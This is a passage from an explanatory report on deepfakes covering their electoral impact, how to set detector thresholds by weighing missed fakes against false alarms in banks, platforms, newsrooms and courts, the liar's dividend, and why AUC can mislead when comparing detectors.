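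The cost estimates are convincing for a single fake but less so for many. A national campaign can easily afford a few hundred dollars for one fake, but at that price it would be expensive to make a different one for each of 500 local candidates. A database of known cases also leaves out any fake that nobody exposed.

The argument about demand also doesn't cover every kind of lie. A partisan may want to believe that an opponent is corrupt, but few people want to believe that their own candidate has dropped out or that their polling station has moved. Such a lie can keep supporters at home without changing anyone's opinion. Kapoor and Narayanan say their analysis may fit best in close, polarised races where the parties are equally able to reach voters.

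### Are older fakes a fair test?

Much of the reassuring evidence comes from fakes that now look crude. The Warren experiment dates from 2020. The Pelosi and Buma videos had minor visual glitches and used imitated voices, and the Austrian deepfake came from a phone app in 2023. If people doubted those fakes because of visible flaws, the results are weak evidence about fakes without them.

The Irish experiment gives some support to this reply. PsyPost reports that 6% of people had a false memory of an invented story when it was presented as text, 14% when it was audio or video, and 25% when it was made with a paid tool. These differences are uncertain because the 443 participants were spread over several groups, and PsyPost warns in its headline that homemade fakes may be no more effective than text. Most viewers took Amacher and colleagues' synthetic speakers for real, which also gives the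 reply some support.

More realistic video removes one reason for doubt, but people also doubt a clip when the politician acts out of character. Viewers recognized the fake clip of Trump resigning mostly because the event was so unlikely, and a sharper image would not have changed that. Realism should therefore help most with plausible lies, such as a small invented concession or a false change in voting arrangements. Researchers have tested such lies less than invented scandals.

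### A fake released just before a vote

A fake released just before an election only has to go undetected until the polls close. Before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, about 20,000 residents received a call in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote. Nobody knows how many stayed home because of it. PolitiFact reports that the man who made the recording said it took him 20 minutes and cost $1. The Federal Communications Commission fined the political consultant behind the call $6 million. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a human impersonator could have recorded the same message, and that it worked only on people who believed the president was phoning them.

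*CivicBench* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026) mentions a fake announcing that Moldova's president had resigned and another announcing that Catherine Connolly had withdrawn from Ireland's presidential election. The second appeared days before the October 2025 vote. Connolly won by a wide margin, but the fake may still have lost her votes. In September 2023, a fake audio clip went viral in Slovakia in the last two days before an election, as the Brennan Center recounts. In it, Michal Šimečka, leader of the Progressive Slovakia party, seemed to discuss rigging the vote. His party came second, and many people have since blamed the clip, but the result alone can't show whether the party would have won without it.

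Experiments don't show how a convincing fake would affect real voters on the eve of an election, because researchers can't ethically release one. Instead, they show fakes to people who have agreed to take part, and tell them the truth afterwards. The fading that Hameleers and colleagues observed over a week would come too late if the polls opened the next morning. But a late fake also has little time to find an audience, and Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, argues that success depends on both timing and attention.

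The effects that matter may also be too small to measure. If a fake reaches 10% of voters and changes the vote of one in a hundred of them, it switches one vote in a thousand, which could decide only a very close race. By the usual statistical standards, an experiment would need about 39,000 people in each group to detect even a much larger shift, from 50% to 51% support. The largest experiment described here had 5,724 people in total.

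## When is a missed fake the costlier error, and when is a false alarm?

The damage from a missed fake may be a known sum, as in fraud, or hard to estimate, as in elections. Either way, the right threshold for a detector depends on how much damage each missed fake and each false alarm does, and on how common fakes are.

### The rule for a single item

Let p be the probability that an item is fake, given everything the operator knows about it, including the detector's score. Let M be the cost of missing a fake and F the cost of a false alarm. If the operator flags the item, there is a 1 − p chance that it is genuine, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × F. If the operator lets it pass, the expected cost is p × M. Flagging costs no more than passing when (1 − p) × F ≤ p × M, which rearranges to:

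**Flag the item when p ≥ F / (F + M)**

If the two errors are equally harmful, the operator should flag anything with at least a 50% chance of being fake. The cut-off drops to 10% if a missed fake is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, and rises to 90% if a false alarm is nine times as harmful as a missed fake.

M (for a missed fake) and F (for a false alarm) are how much more the wrong decision costs than the right one would have for the same item. Suppose a bank responds to each flag with a €20 phone call. It pays for that call even when the item is fake, so if a successful fraud would cost €5,000, M is €4,980 and F is €20. The cut-off is then 20/5,000, or 0.4%.

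The rule needs a probability, so the operator has to calibrate the score for the collection the item comes from. A clip that scores 0.62 is far more likely to be fake if half the items in its collection are fake than if one in a thousand is.

### Two settings and 100,000 items

To compare thresholds, an operator can average the cost over all the items checked:

**Expected cost per item = prevalence × miss rate × M + (1 − prevalence) × false-alarm rate × F**

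Suppose a detector checks 100,000 items, of which 1% are fake. Setting A catches 90% of the fakes and flags 1% of the genuine items. Setting B has a lower threshold, so it catches 99% of the fakes but flags 10% of the genuine items.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes caught (of 1,000) | 900 | 990 |
| Missed fakes | 100 | 10 |
| False alarms (of 99,000 genuine items) | 990 | 9,900 |
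| Precision (share of flagged items that are fake) | 47.6% | 9.1% |

The expected cost per item is 0.001M + 0.0099F at setting A and 0.0001M + 0.099F at setting B. Switching from A to B prevents 90 misses and adds 8,910 false alarms, so B has the lower expected cost only if a miss costs more than 99 times as much as a false alarm. If only 0.1% of the items are fake, the switch prevents 9 misses and adds 8,991 false alarms, and the break-even ratio rises to 999.

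The operator could also do without the detector, and either flag nothing or treat every item as suspect. With those two options included, the cheapest choice depends on how many false alarms one missed fake is worth:

| Cheapest choice | If 1% of items are fake | If 0.1% are fake |
|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | M below 1.1 × F | M below 11.1 × F |
| Setting A | 1.1 to 99 | 11.1 to 999 |
| Setting B | 99 to 8,910 | 999 to 89,910 |
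| Flag everything | above 8,910 | above 89,910 |

So knowing that missed fakes are worse isn't enough to set the threshold. At 1% prevalence, the stricter setting B would waste money even if a missed fake cost 50 times as much as a false alarm. But if a miss is expensive enough, no item should skip further checks because of a detector's result.

Operators rarely know the prevalence precisely, and a tenfold error in their estimate shifts these break-even points roughly tenfold. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend calculating precision for a range of plausible prevalences.

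### Why precision falls when fakes are rare

Precision depends on the mix of items as well as on the detector:

**Precision = (prevalence × detection rate) / (prevalence × detection rate + (1 − prevalence) × false-alarm rate)**

In the first section's invented test of 100 fakes and 100 genuine clips, the detector flagged 90 clips at the 0.5 threshold, and 80 of them were fake, a precision of 89%. If the same detector screened uploads of which 1% were fake, its precision would be 7.5%. Its error rates would be the same, but for every fake there would be 99 genuine clips that could trigger a false alarm.

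Ho and colleagues use setting A's error rates to show how far precision can fall when fakes are rare. At a prevalence of 0.1%, precision is 8.3%, or about eleven false alarms for every attack stopped. At 0.01%, it is 0.9%. When fakes are rare, lowering the false-alarm rate improves precision far more than raising the detection rate. At 0.1% prevalence, cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise precision to 47.4%, while catching every fake at setting A's false-alarm rate would raise it only to 9.1%.

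This arithmetic is old, but people who deploy detectors can seldom check it because they don't know which of the flagged items are genuine. In *Prevalence Determines Precision*, Huang, Wan and Ou (2026) found a case outside deepfakes where this check was possible. Their detector treated each sudden move in the price of US stock futures as a sign of a scheduled economic announcement, and official calendars showed which detections matched a real one.

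| Dates searched | Share with a real announcement | Share of detections that were false |
|---|---|---|
| US central bank's meeting calendar | 100% | 0% |
| First Fridays of the month | 82% | 9.0% |
| Business days 6 to 16 of the month | 10.5% | 81.7% |

The 0% came from a set in which every date had an announcement, so false alarms were impossible and the figure is not evidence of a good detector. Averaging the precision on the first two sets would have predicted 95.5% on the third. The precision formula predicted 17.7%, and the actual figure was 18.3%. A vendor of deepfake detectors that quotes precision from a test set made up mostly of fakes can lead buyers to the same kind of overestimate.

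A setting with low precision can still be worth using. When 1% of items are fake, ten of every eleven flags at setting B are false, yet B is the right choice if a miss does 200 times as much harm as a false alarm. This assumes that staff act on every flag. If they get tired of false alarms and dismiss one flag in ten unread, B's effective detection rate drops from 99% to 89%, which is worse than setting A with attentive staff.

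### A bank, a platform and a newsroom

For a bank, a false alarm can cost as little as one phone call. Suppose again that the call costs €20, that 0.1% of payment requests rely on a deepfake, that a call always exposes the fraud, and that stolen money is never recovered. For payments below about €240, the bank should call nobody. Between €240 and €20,000, it should call when setting A flags the request, and between €20,000 and about €1.8 million, when setting B does. Above that, it should call before every payment, whether or not the detector flags the request. The €95 million that left Fideuram was more than 50 times that €1.8 million threshold.

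These limits are probably too high for large payments. Fraudsters prefer large payments, so fakes should be more common among them. Ho and colleagues point out that a bank can therefore improve precision by checking only high-value decisions, where prevalence is higher. They also note that more false alarms can be justified when a flag leads to a callback before a large transfer than when it blocks a routine call. If the bank responds to a flag by freezing the account, F includes the harm to a customer who can't pay the rent, so the bank needs much stronger evidence.

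A platform can respond to a suspicious video by labelling it, showing it to fewer people or removing it, and the harm from a false alarm depends on the response. Mistakenly labelling a holiday video does little harm, but removing a genuine video of police violence could hide the only record of it. A single threshold for all three responses would therefore be wrong for at least some of them.

A platform can also send doubtful videos to a human reviewer. Suppose a review costs 1 unit and is always correct, a wrongful removal costs 20, and a missed fake costs 50. Without reviewers, the platform should remove a video when the probability that it is fake is at least 20/70, or about 29%. With reviewers, it should leave up videos below 2%, remove those above 95%, and send the rest for review. Real reviewers make mistakes, which narrows the range in which a review is worth its cost.

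The number of videos limits this approach. If a platform receives 10 million videos a day and 0.1% are fake, setting A catches 9,000 fakes, misses 1,000 and flags 99,900 genuine videos. Reviewing all 108,900 flagged videos for two minutes each would take about 450 people working eight-hour shifts every day. Most of the harm from errors also falls on users, such as viewers who send money to a fake celebrity or people who lose their audience when their genuine videos disappear, so a threshold that suits the platform financially may not suit anyone else.

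A newsroom with an unverified clip has to decide whether to broadcast it, and perhaps also whether to publicly call it a fake. Suppose broadcasting a fake does as much damage as holding back 20 genuine clips for an hour. The editor should then hold any clip with at least a 1 in 21 chance (4.8%) of being fake. If falsely calling a genuine clip fake does 20 times as much damage as saying nothing about a fake one, the editor should make the accusation only when the chance that the clip is fake is at least 20 in 21 (95%). The editor should hold a clip with a 30% chance of being fake, but not publicly call it fake. Jia and colleagues similarly write that a detector's score can be strong enough to justify putting an item up for review but far too weak to justify a public accusation.

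### Courts

US federal courts currently admit recordings fairly easily. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party offering a recording needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it genuine, and can usually meet that standard with testimony from someone who knows what the recording shows. The jury then decides how much to believe it.

*Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) describes a possible stricter test for suspected deepfakes. Judge Jesse Furman chairs the committee, which drafts changes to these rules. Under its working draft of a new Rule 901(c), a party that calls a recording a deepfake would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that generative AI had fabricated at least part of it. The party offering the recording would then have to convince the judge that it is more likely than not authentic.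 A witness's word would not ordinarily be enough for this, because a good fake can deceive someone who knows the people or events it shows.

"More likely than not" sets the cut-off at 50%, which matches the cost rule when both errors are equally harmful. In a criminal trial they often aren't. The English jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. Taken literally, that ratio makes convicting an innocent person ten times as bad as freeing a guilty one. If the prosecution offers a video that decides the case, admitting a fake convicts an innocent person and excluding a genuine video frees a guilty one, so the judge should exclude it when the probability p that it is fake is at least 1/11, or 9%. If the defence offers the video, the consequences are reversed, and the judge should exclude it only when p is at least 10/11, or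 91%. The draft rule applies 50% to both sides, which is simpler, and the prosecution must still prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

The draft is not in force and may never be. The committee decided in May 2026 that an amendment on deepfakes was "not warranted" for now, because courts had seen few of them, but it wants a text ready in case more appear. It returned to the subject in Boston on 15 October, where, according to *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026), an OpenAI lawyer said she did not believe a scientific method for detecting AI images would exist in the future. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider effort to write evidence rules for AI.

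That effort includes a separate proposal, Rule 707, for material that everyone agrees came from AI. A party offering AI output without an expert witness would have to show that the output is reliable, normally by calling an expert after all. A detector's verdict presented to a jury seems to fall under this rule. The judges' committee that oversees all federal rule changes sent the proposal back for further study in June 2026, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The rule can't take effect for more than three years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). Even if it does take effect, a judge could probably still consult a detector when deciding whether to admit a recording, because most evidence rules don't bind judges on that question.

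The committee's caution rests partly on a survey of federal judges by the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency. Of the 931 who replied, 15 had seen a litigant challenge a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake. Brinsa objects that the survey counts only challenges, so it misses fakes that nobody questioned. He cites a Texas case in which a confidential informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material that led to an indictment. The government later dropped the case, and the fabrication became public when a court sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. The case shows that false evidence can lead to an indictment without being challenged, though nobody has established that the informant used AI.

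### How false alarms help liars

People can benefit from dismissing real evidence as fake, an advantage that the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named the "liar's dividend". Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno measured it in *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), with five survey experiments on more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of real scandals involving politicians, but the researchers invented the politicians' responses. In some versions, the politician falsely called the story misinformation, either saying that nobody can know what is true any more or rallying supporters against opponents who had supposedly made it up. In others, the politician apologised or did not respond.

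Both kinds of false claim raised support for the politician, including among people from the other party, and worked better than apologising or keeping quiet. The experiments found this liar's dividend when the scandal was reported in writing, but the claims were largely ineffective against video, the kind of evidence that deepfakes imitate. The claims also did not lower general trust in the media.

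That reassurance may not last. The experiments took place before today's video generators existed, when participants had better reason to think a video was hard to fake. The politicians in them also offered no proof, so the experiments didn't test what happens when a liar can cite a detector's verdict, which looks like proof.

A false alarm can discredit real evidence. In October 2023, after Hamas attacked Israel, the Israeli government published a photograph of a baby's burned body. A free online detector labelled it AI-generated, and people spread the result as evidence of a hoax. 404 Media reported that the image-forensics specialist Hany Farid found no sign of AI generation. In Myanmar in 2021, the military broadcast a video in which a detained politician, Phyo Min Thein, accused the deposed leader Aung San Suu Kyi of taking bribes. Online detectors flagged it as a deepfake, and many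 people believed them. Specialists thought it was probably a real recording, possibly of a forced statement, so the false alarm drew attention away from what the military might have done to Phyo Min Thein.

Anyone who wants to discredit a genuine recording can try several detectors and publish only a result that labels it fake. If ten detectors each flag 1% of genuine recordings and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one flags a given genuine recording is 9.6%. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, it is 65%. Detectors trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes, so the real chance is probably lower, but still higher than the rate for any single detector.

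The liar's dividend is also a reason to reduce missed fakes, as well as false alarms. When a fake deceives many people before anyone exposes it, the next liar who dismisses a genuine recording as fake becomes more believable. A detector can also help rebut a liar by passing the recording, and a low miss rate matters most for that. If a recording is initially as likely to be genuine as fake, a pass at setting A raises the chance that it is genuine to 91%, and a pass at setting B raises it to 99%. However, setting B fails to pass 10% of genuine recordings.

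Courts have some protection against unsupported claims that evidence is fake. Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges* concludes from the judges' survey that an objection that calls evidence a deepfake without any support would fail in most federal courtrooms. The notes to the draft rule cite a New York case, Lee v. City of Troy, where the court overturned a judgment for the defendant because the defence lawyer had told the jury, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured".

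The Canadian Judicial Council now advises judges on both errors. Lee (2026) explains in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* that judges are advised neither to accept a claim of fakery merely because the technology exists nor to dismiss it out of hand. The guidance cites R. v. Medow, an Ontario case in which the judge accepted that deepfakes are improving but rejected unsupported claims that police body-camera footage had been manipulated. Mach (2026) reports in *Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada’s rules* that Canadian lawyers expect more fake evidence and more false claims of fakery.

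A detector's false alarm could make such a claim look better supported. Under the US draft, it might help a party meet the first requirement and so force the other side to prove that a genuine recording is authentic. Proving this can be expensive, and a bystander who filmed an assault on a phone may have neither the original file nor the money for an expert.

### Honest people locked out

False alarms in identity checks cause harm that the public doesn't see. If 1% of 100,000 applicants for a bank account use a deepfake, setting B stops 990 of them and turns away 9,900 honest people. Being turned away is an inconvenience for someone who can take a passport to a branch, but someone who lives far from a branch, or needs the account to receive wages, may lose much more. The bank loses only a customer, so it has little reason to measure the harm to the person it rejected.

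An automated decision can be very hard to reverse. In 2022 the New York Times reported on a father in San Francisco who had photographed his toddler's swollen groin for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures as child abuse, and the company closed his account, so he lost his e-mail, his phone number and years of photographs. Police cleared him, but Google refused to restore the account. No deepfake detector was involved, but a company that treats a deepfake flag as final could do the same kind of damage. A quick, reliable appeal lowers F, so the operator can use a lower threshold and catch more fakes.

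Errors may also fall repeatedly on the same people. An average false-alarm rate of 1% could mean that everyone has a small chance of rejection on each attempt, or that the software always rejects one person in a hundred because of their phone camera or skin tone. Trying again helps only in the first case.

### Sexual deepfakes

The cost rule assumes that a fake does harm by passing as real. Sexual deepfakes, which show a real person naked or in a sexual act that never took place, harm that person even if every viewer knows they are fake. Jia and colleagues observe that misusing someone's identity can hurt them even if the fake isn't perfectly deceptive, and that losing control over one's own image can itself be the injury. An "AI-generated" label corrects viewers' false beliefs about what happened, but it doesn't remove the image from their phones.

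A platform that receives a complaint about such an image needs to know whether the person shown agreed to its publication, but a detector can only indicate whether the image is fake. The platform should remove an intimate image published without consent whether it is fake or genuine, so neither a missed fake nor a false alarm changes the right decision. A missed fake leads to the wrong decision only if the platform mistakenly limits removal to fakes.

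Lawmakers increasingly take this view. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 covers real and AI-made intimate images published without consent, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a valid request. Britain's Online Safety Act applies to images that show or appear to show a person.

A detector can still be useful when the harm depends on whether someone believes a video is real. If a blackmailer threatens to send a fabricated video to a victim's employer, a reliable finding that it is fake could protect the victim's job. Missing the fake could harm the victim, because the result would seem to confirm that the video is real.

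For police who investigate images of child sexual abuse, a false alarm is usually more harmful than a missed fake. If a detector wrongly calls a genuine image AI-made, investigators may stop looking for a child who needs rescue. If it misses a fake, they may spend weeks searching for a child who doesn't exist, which takes time away from real victims. Even a correct "fake" verdict doesn't rule out a real victim, because offenders also make synthetic images from photographs of real children.

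## What does AUC measure, and what does it hide?

A bank, a platform and a newsroom may each want a different threshold on the same detector. Researchers who compare detectors therefore like a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold, and most of them use the AUC, the area under the ROC curve. (ROC stands for "receiver operating characteristic", a name that comes from radar.)

### Drawing the curve for eight clips

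Suppose a detector gives these invented scores to four fakes and four genuine clips:

| | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fakes** | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| **Genuine clips** | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The ROC curve starts at a threshold so high that the detector flags nothing, then shows how the detection and false-alarm rates change as the threshold drops past one score at a time. Each newly flagged fake raises the detection rate by a quarter and moves the curve up, while each newly flagged genuine clip raises the false-alarm rate by a quarter and moves the curve right.

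| Threshold | Newly flagged | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | nothing | 0% | 0% |
| 0.95 | fake | 0% | 25% |
| 0.80 | fake | 0% | 50% |
| 0.70 | genuine | 25% | 50% |
| 0.60 | fake | 25% | 75% |
| 0.40 | genuine | 50% | 75% |
| 0.35 | fake | 50% | 100% |
| 0.20 | genuine | 75% | 100% |
| 0.10 | genuine | 100% | 100% |

The curve moves right four times, at heights of 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 1. Each move adds a strip 0.25 wide to the area under the curve, so the AUC is 0.25 × (0.5 + 0.75 + 1 + 1) = 0.8125.

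Counting pairs of one fake and one genuine clip gives the same number without a curve. Four fakes and four genuine clips make 16 pairs, and the fake scores higher in 13 of them, so the AUC is 13/16, or 0.8125. In the other three pairs, the fake at 0.60 scores below the genuine clip at 0.70, and the fake at 0.35 scores below the genuine clips at 0.70 and 0.40. The two methods agree because each strip under the curve belongs to one genuine clip, and its height is the share of fakes that score above that clip.

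For any test set, with ties counted as half a pair:

**AUC = (pairs in which the fake scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) / (number of fakes × number of genuine items)**

The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen fake scores above a randomly chosen genuine item. A detector that guesses gets about 0.5, and one that ranks every fake above every genuine item gets 1.

### Why researchers adopted it

Accuracy depends on the mix of genuine and fake items in the test set, which is the reason *Cross-Branch Orthogonality for Improved Generalization in Face Deepfake Detection* (2025) gives for reporting AUC instead. The program that would score 79% on Deshmukh and colleagues' images by always answering "fake" would have an AUC of 0.5, because every pair would be a tie. Copying every genuine clip in a test set a hundred times would leave the AUC unchanged, because the numbers of correct and incorrect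 pairs would increase by the same factor.

AUC also needs no decisions from the person who calculates it. Hand (2009) points out in *Measuring classifier performance* that two researchers with the same scores will get the same AUC, even if they disagree about the costs of the two errors.

AUC does not depend on how many fakes a test set contains, but it depends heavily on which fakes and genuine recordings are in it. *Cross-Branch Orthogonality* overstates this when it calls AUC "immune to the distribution of the data". An operator who needs to know how many alarms will be false also needs to know the prevalence of fakes.

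### A perfect AUC with a useless threshold

*A Sanity Check for Multi-In-Domain Face Forgery Detection in the Real World* (Cheng, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that gives every fake a score of 0.9 and every genuine item a score of 0.8. Its AUC is 1, but at a threshold of 0.5 it flags everything as fake, so its accuracy on a test set that is half fake is 50%, no better than guessing.

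AUC uses only the order of the scores, so halving or squaring every score leaves it unchanged but can completely change which items score above 0.5. A threshold of 0.85 would make this detector perfect, but to find that threshold the operator needs labelled examples that resemble the items the detector will check.

Real detectors show a milder version of this. In *Beyond Frame-Level Accuracy* (2026), a video detector tested on an unfamiliar dataset still ranked fakes above genuine videos more often than chance in all three training runs, but its accuracy at the 0.5 threshold fell sharply. The equal error rate, the usual headline figure in research on cloned speech, has a similar problem. It is the error rate at the threshold where misses and false alarms are equally frequent. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *When EER Hides Deployment Failure*, found that a leading speech detector had a low equal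 error rate on familiar data but its threshold transferred poorly to new data.

### How many fakes can a detector with an AUC of 0.90 miss?

Even with a well-chosen threshold, the AUC doesn't determine the miss rate. A simple model shows how much is left open. Suppose the genuine items' scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the fakes' scores follow another with mean d and standard deviation r. Let Φ(x) be the share of a standard normal distribution below x. Then:

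**AUC = Φ(d / √(1 + r²))**

**Miss rate = Φ((t − d) / r)**, where t is the threshold

The AUC is the chance that a random fake scores higher than a random genuine item. The gap between their scores is normal, with mean d and standard deviation √(1 + r²), and the first formula gives the probability that this gap is positive. For a false-alarm rate of 1%, t is 2.326, the score that 1% of genuine items exceed, and for 5% it is 1.645.

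An AUC of 0.90 requires d / √(1 + r²) = 1.282. If both groups have the same spread (r = 1), d is 1.812, and the miss rate at 1% false alarms is Φ(0.514), or 70%. Changing the spread of the fakes' scores and adjusting d to keep the AUC at 0.90 gives very different results:

| Spread of fakes' scores | Fakes missed at 1% false alarms | Fakes missed at 5% false alarms | False alarms if only 1% of fakes are missed |
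|---|---|---|---|
| Half that of genuine items | 96% | 66% | 39% |
| Equal | 70% | 43% | 70% |
| Twice that of genuine items | 39% | 27% | 96% |

These figures illustrate the arithmetic and don't describe any real detector. Scores between 0 and 1 can't be exactly normally distributed, but the ROC curve depends only on their order, so the model requires only that some order-preserving rescaling would make both groups normal.

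All three detectors in the table have the same AUC, yet their ROC curves cross. The detector whose scores for fakes are widely spread is best for a newsroom that must almost never make a false accusation, because many of its fakes score far above any genuine item. It is worst for a bank that wants to catch nearly every fake, because other fakes score as low as the most ordinary genuine items. Crossing curves are common. Hand cites a comparison of several classifiers on ten datasets, where a single classifier was best at every threshold on only one dataset.

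AUC can hide poor performance at low false-alarm rates because it averages the detection rate over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 100%, counting each equally. Rates below 1% make up only a hundredth of that average, so a detector could miss every fake at those rates and still have an AUC of 0.99. Some researchers therefore measure only a chosen part of the area under the ROC curve (partial AUC) or report the detection rate at one false-alarm rate.

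A very high AUC makes unexpectedly high error rates less likely but doesn't rule them out. In the equal-spread model, settings A and B from the previous section lie on the same curve, which has an AUC of 0.995. The detector still misses 10% of fakes at setting A and flags 10% of genuine items at setting B.

### When each dataset needs its own threshold

Researchers often train a detector on one dataset, calculate its AUC on several others, and report the average. This average can be high even when no single threshold works for all the datasets.

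Suppose a detector scores studio recordings 0.2 if they are genuine and 0.4 if they are fake, and phone recordings 0.7 if genuine and 0.9 if fake. The AUC is 1 on each set, so the average is also 1. But a threshold of 0.3 flags every genuine phone recording, and a threshold of 0.8 misses every studio fake. No single threshold works for both sets, because genuine phone recordings score higher than studio fakes. An operator who knew where each recording came from could use two thresholds, but a platform usually receives a mixture without source labels.

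Cheng and colleagues found this problem in detectors that they had trained on four face datasets together. One of them, Effort, produced these error rates on two of the four:

| Effort's errors | Missed fakes | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Celeb-DF-v2 | 1.5% | 47.9% |
| WildDeepfake | 34.5% | 11.8% |

Effort's scores are evidently higher on Celeb-DF-v2, a set of celebrity face swaps, than on WildDeepfake, a set of videos collected from the internet. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms on Celeb-DF-v2 but add missed fakes on WildDeepfake.

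To include such shifts in the result, Cheng and colleagues put all the test sets together and calculate one AUC, which they call the Summarized AUC. In the invented example it would be 0.75, because the detector puts studio fakes below genuine phone recordings. In general, if the pool consists of K datasets of equal size and composition:

**Pooled AUC = (1/K) × average AUC within datasets + ((K − 1)/K) × average AUC across datasets**

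"Across" means the fakes come from one dataset and the genuine items from another. With five datasets, 80% of the pairs in the pool are across datasets, and the usual average leaves them all out.

Pooling has a drawback too, because a large dataset can dominate the result. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) avoids this by comparing the images from each generator separately with five collections of real photographs and averaging the five AUCs. This gives every collection equal weight, but the average can still hide a failure on one of them. For example, four AUCs of 0.98 and one of 0.60 average 0.90, but the detector would perform much worse than that for a user whose photographs resemble the collection that scored 0.60.

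*Honest Fusion Evaluation for Cross-Domain Deepfake Detection* (Collins, Li and Nguyen, 2026) also reports the AUC on the worst group of related datasets. Combining four detectors, with scores calibrated to a common scale, raised this worst-group AUC by 4.2 percentage points over the best single detector and raised the detection rate at a low false-alarm rate by 21.2 points.

### Two measures called Cross-AUC

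Two teams proposed measures named Cross-AUC within a few months of each other in 2026, and the measures are different.

In *Rethinking Cross-Domain Evaluation for Face Forgery Detection with Semantic Fine-grained Alignment*, Luo, Chen and Liu (2026) calculate AUC only across datasets, comparing the genuine items of one test set with the fakes of another. Their five test sets give 20 AUCs, and they report the average and the lowest.

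Their average AUCs hardly change, although they write of "substantial performance drops". Among their ten detectors, Forensics Adapter has the largest drop, from 0.905 to 0.881, and the older Xception goes from 0.775 to 0.774. The lowest values are much more informative. Forensics Adapter has an AUC of 0.914 on the dataset Celeb-DF-v1 and 0.890 on the dataset DFDCP. When the genuine items come from one dataset and the fakes from the other, its AUC is 0.980 for one pairing and 0.665 for the reverse.

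The averages hide this because a shift in scores raises some AUCs and lowers others. If scores run high on one dataset, its fakes become easier to separate from another dataset's genuine items, but its own genuine items become harder to separate from the other dataset's fakes. The gain and loss largely cancel out, except that AUC cannot rise above 1, which may be why the detector with the highest AUC lost the most. An average across datasets therefore has some of the weakness that Luo and colleagues wanted to fix, and should be reported with the result for the worst pair. Their own new detector has the best worst-pair result, 0.747, on the measure they designed.

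In *When AUC Misleads*, Nguyen, Radoi and colleagues (2026) propose Cross-AUC, which combines the average AUC within datasets with a measure of how far apart the scores of fakes and genuine items are. They call this separation "polarization" and measure it with the Wasserstein distance, the average distance scores would have to move to turn one group's distribution into the other's. In the example with scores of 0.9 and 0.8, the distance is 0.1. A detector that gave fakes 0.95 and genuine items 0.05 would also have an AUC of 1, but its distance would be 0.9.

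The distance between the average scores of fakes and genuine items matters because scores have a limited range. If fakes average 0.9 more than genuine items on a scale from 0 to 1, the fakes must average at least 0.9 and the genuine items at most 0.1. If this holds in every dataset, these averages can vary only slightly between datasets, and a threshold of 0.5 should work reasonably well on all of them.

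Nguyen and colleagues tested the measure on seven benchmark datasets. According to an AI-written summary on a site run by Germany's Fraunhofer AISEC institute, the average AUC consistently overestimated how well detectors did on the datasets combined, and the new measure came closer. Most leading detectors did noticeably worse on unfamiliar data, where the scores for fake and genuine items were also closer together.

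Unlike AUC, which by design depends only on how items are ranked, this version depends on the values of the scores. A developer could therefore increase the distance by stretching a detector's scores towards 0 and 1, without improving the ranking of any item. This would be a real improvement if it aligned the scores of different datasets around 0.5. Otherwise, it would only make the detector look more certain.

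### Frames or whole videos

Researchers can compute a video detector's AUC over individual frames or over whole videos. For a video-level AUC, they usually average each video's frame scores and rank the videos by those averages.

Averaging a video's frame scores tends to raise the AUC, because an odd score in one frame matters less. Suppose a fake has frame scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, and a genuine video scores 0.4 in all three frames. The fake frame scores higher in six of the nine possible pairs, so the frame-level AUC is 0.67. The video averages are 0.7 and 0.4, so the video-level AUC is 1.

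In the tests by Luo and colleagues, all ten detectors had a higher average AUC for videos than for frames:

| Average over five datasets | Frame-level AUC | Video-level AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Xception | 0.775 | 0.818 |
| Forensics Adapter | 0.905 | 0.944 |
| Luo and colleagues' detector | 0.886 | 0.940 |

The new detector scores slightly below Forensics Adapter at both levels, but comparing its 0.940 at one level with Forensics Adapter's 0.905 at the other would make it look clearly better. Readers need to know which level each paper used before comparing their results.

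Averaging frame scores can also hide a short manipulation. If a forger changes one sentence in a speech and the detector gives 0.95 to two of the video's 20 frames and 0.1 to the rest, the video's score is 0.185. A genuine video with 0.2 in every frame would rank as more suspicious. For such fakes, the highest frame score might be a better summary than the average, but one badly compressed frame could then cause a false alarm.

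### Hand's objection

The statistician David Hand raised a deeper objection in 2009. People use AUC to judge how well a classifier sorts items into two groups when they don't know how serious each kind of error is. Hand showed that by using AUC this way, they implicitly assume how serious the errors are, and that this assumption changes from one classifier to the next.

His argument starts from the previous section's cut-off, F / (F + M), where F is the cost of a false alarm and M is the cost of a missed fake. For a given detector, each value of this fraction has a threshold that minimizes expected loss. If the costs are uncertain, a researcher can calculate that minimum loss for every possible value and average the results, giving more weight to the values that seem more likely.

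Hand proved that AUC amounts to such an average. If the weights on the thresholds follow the scores that the detector gave to the tested items, and F and M are scaled to add up to 1, then for a smooth ROC curve without dents:

**Average loss = 2 × prevalence × (1 − prevalence) × (1 − AUC)**

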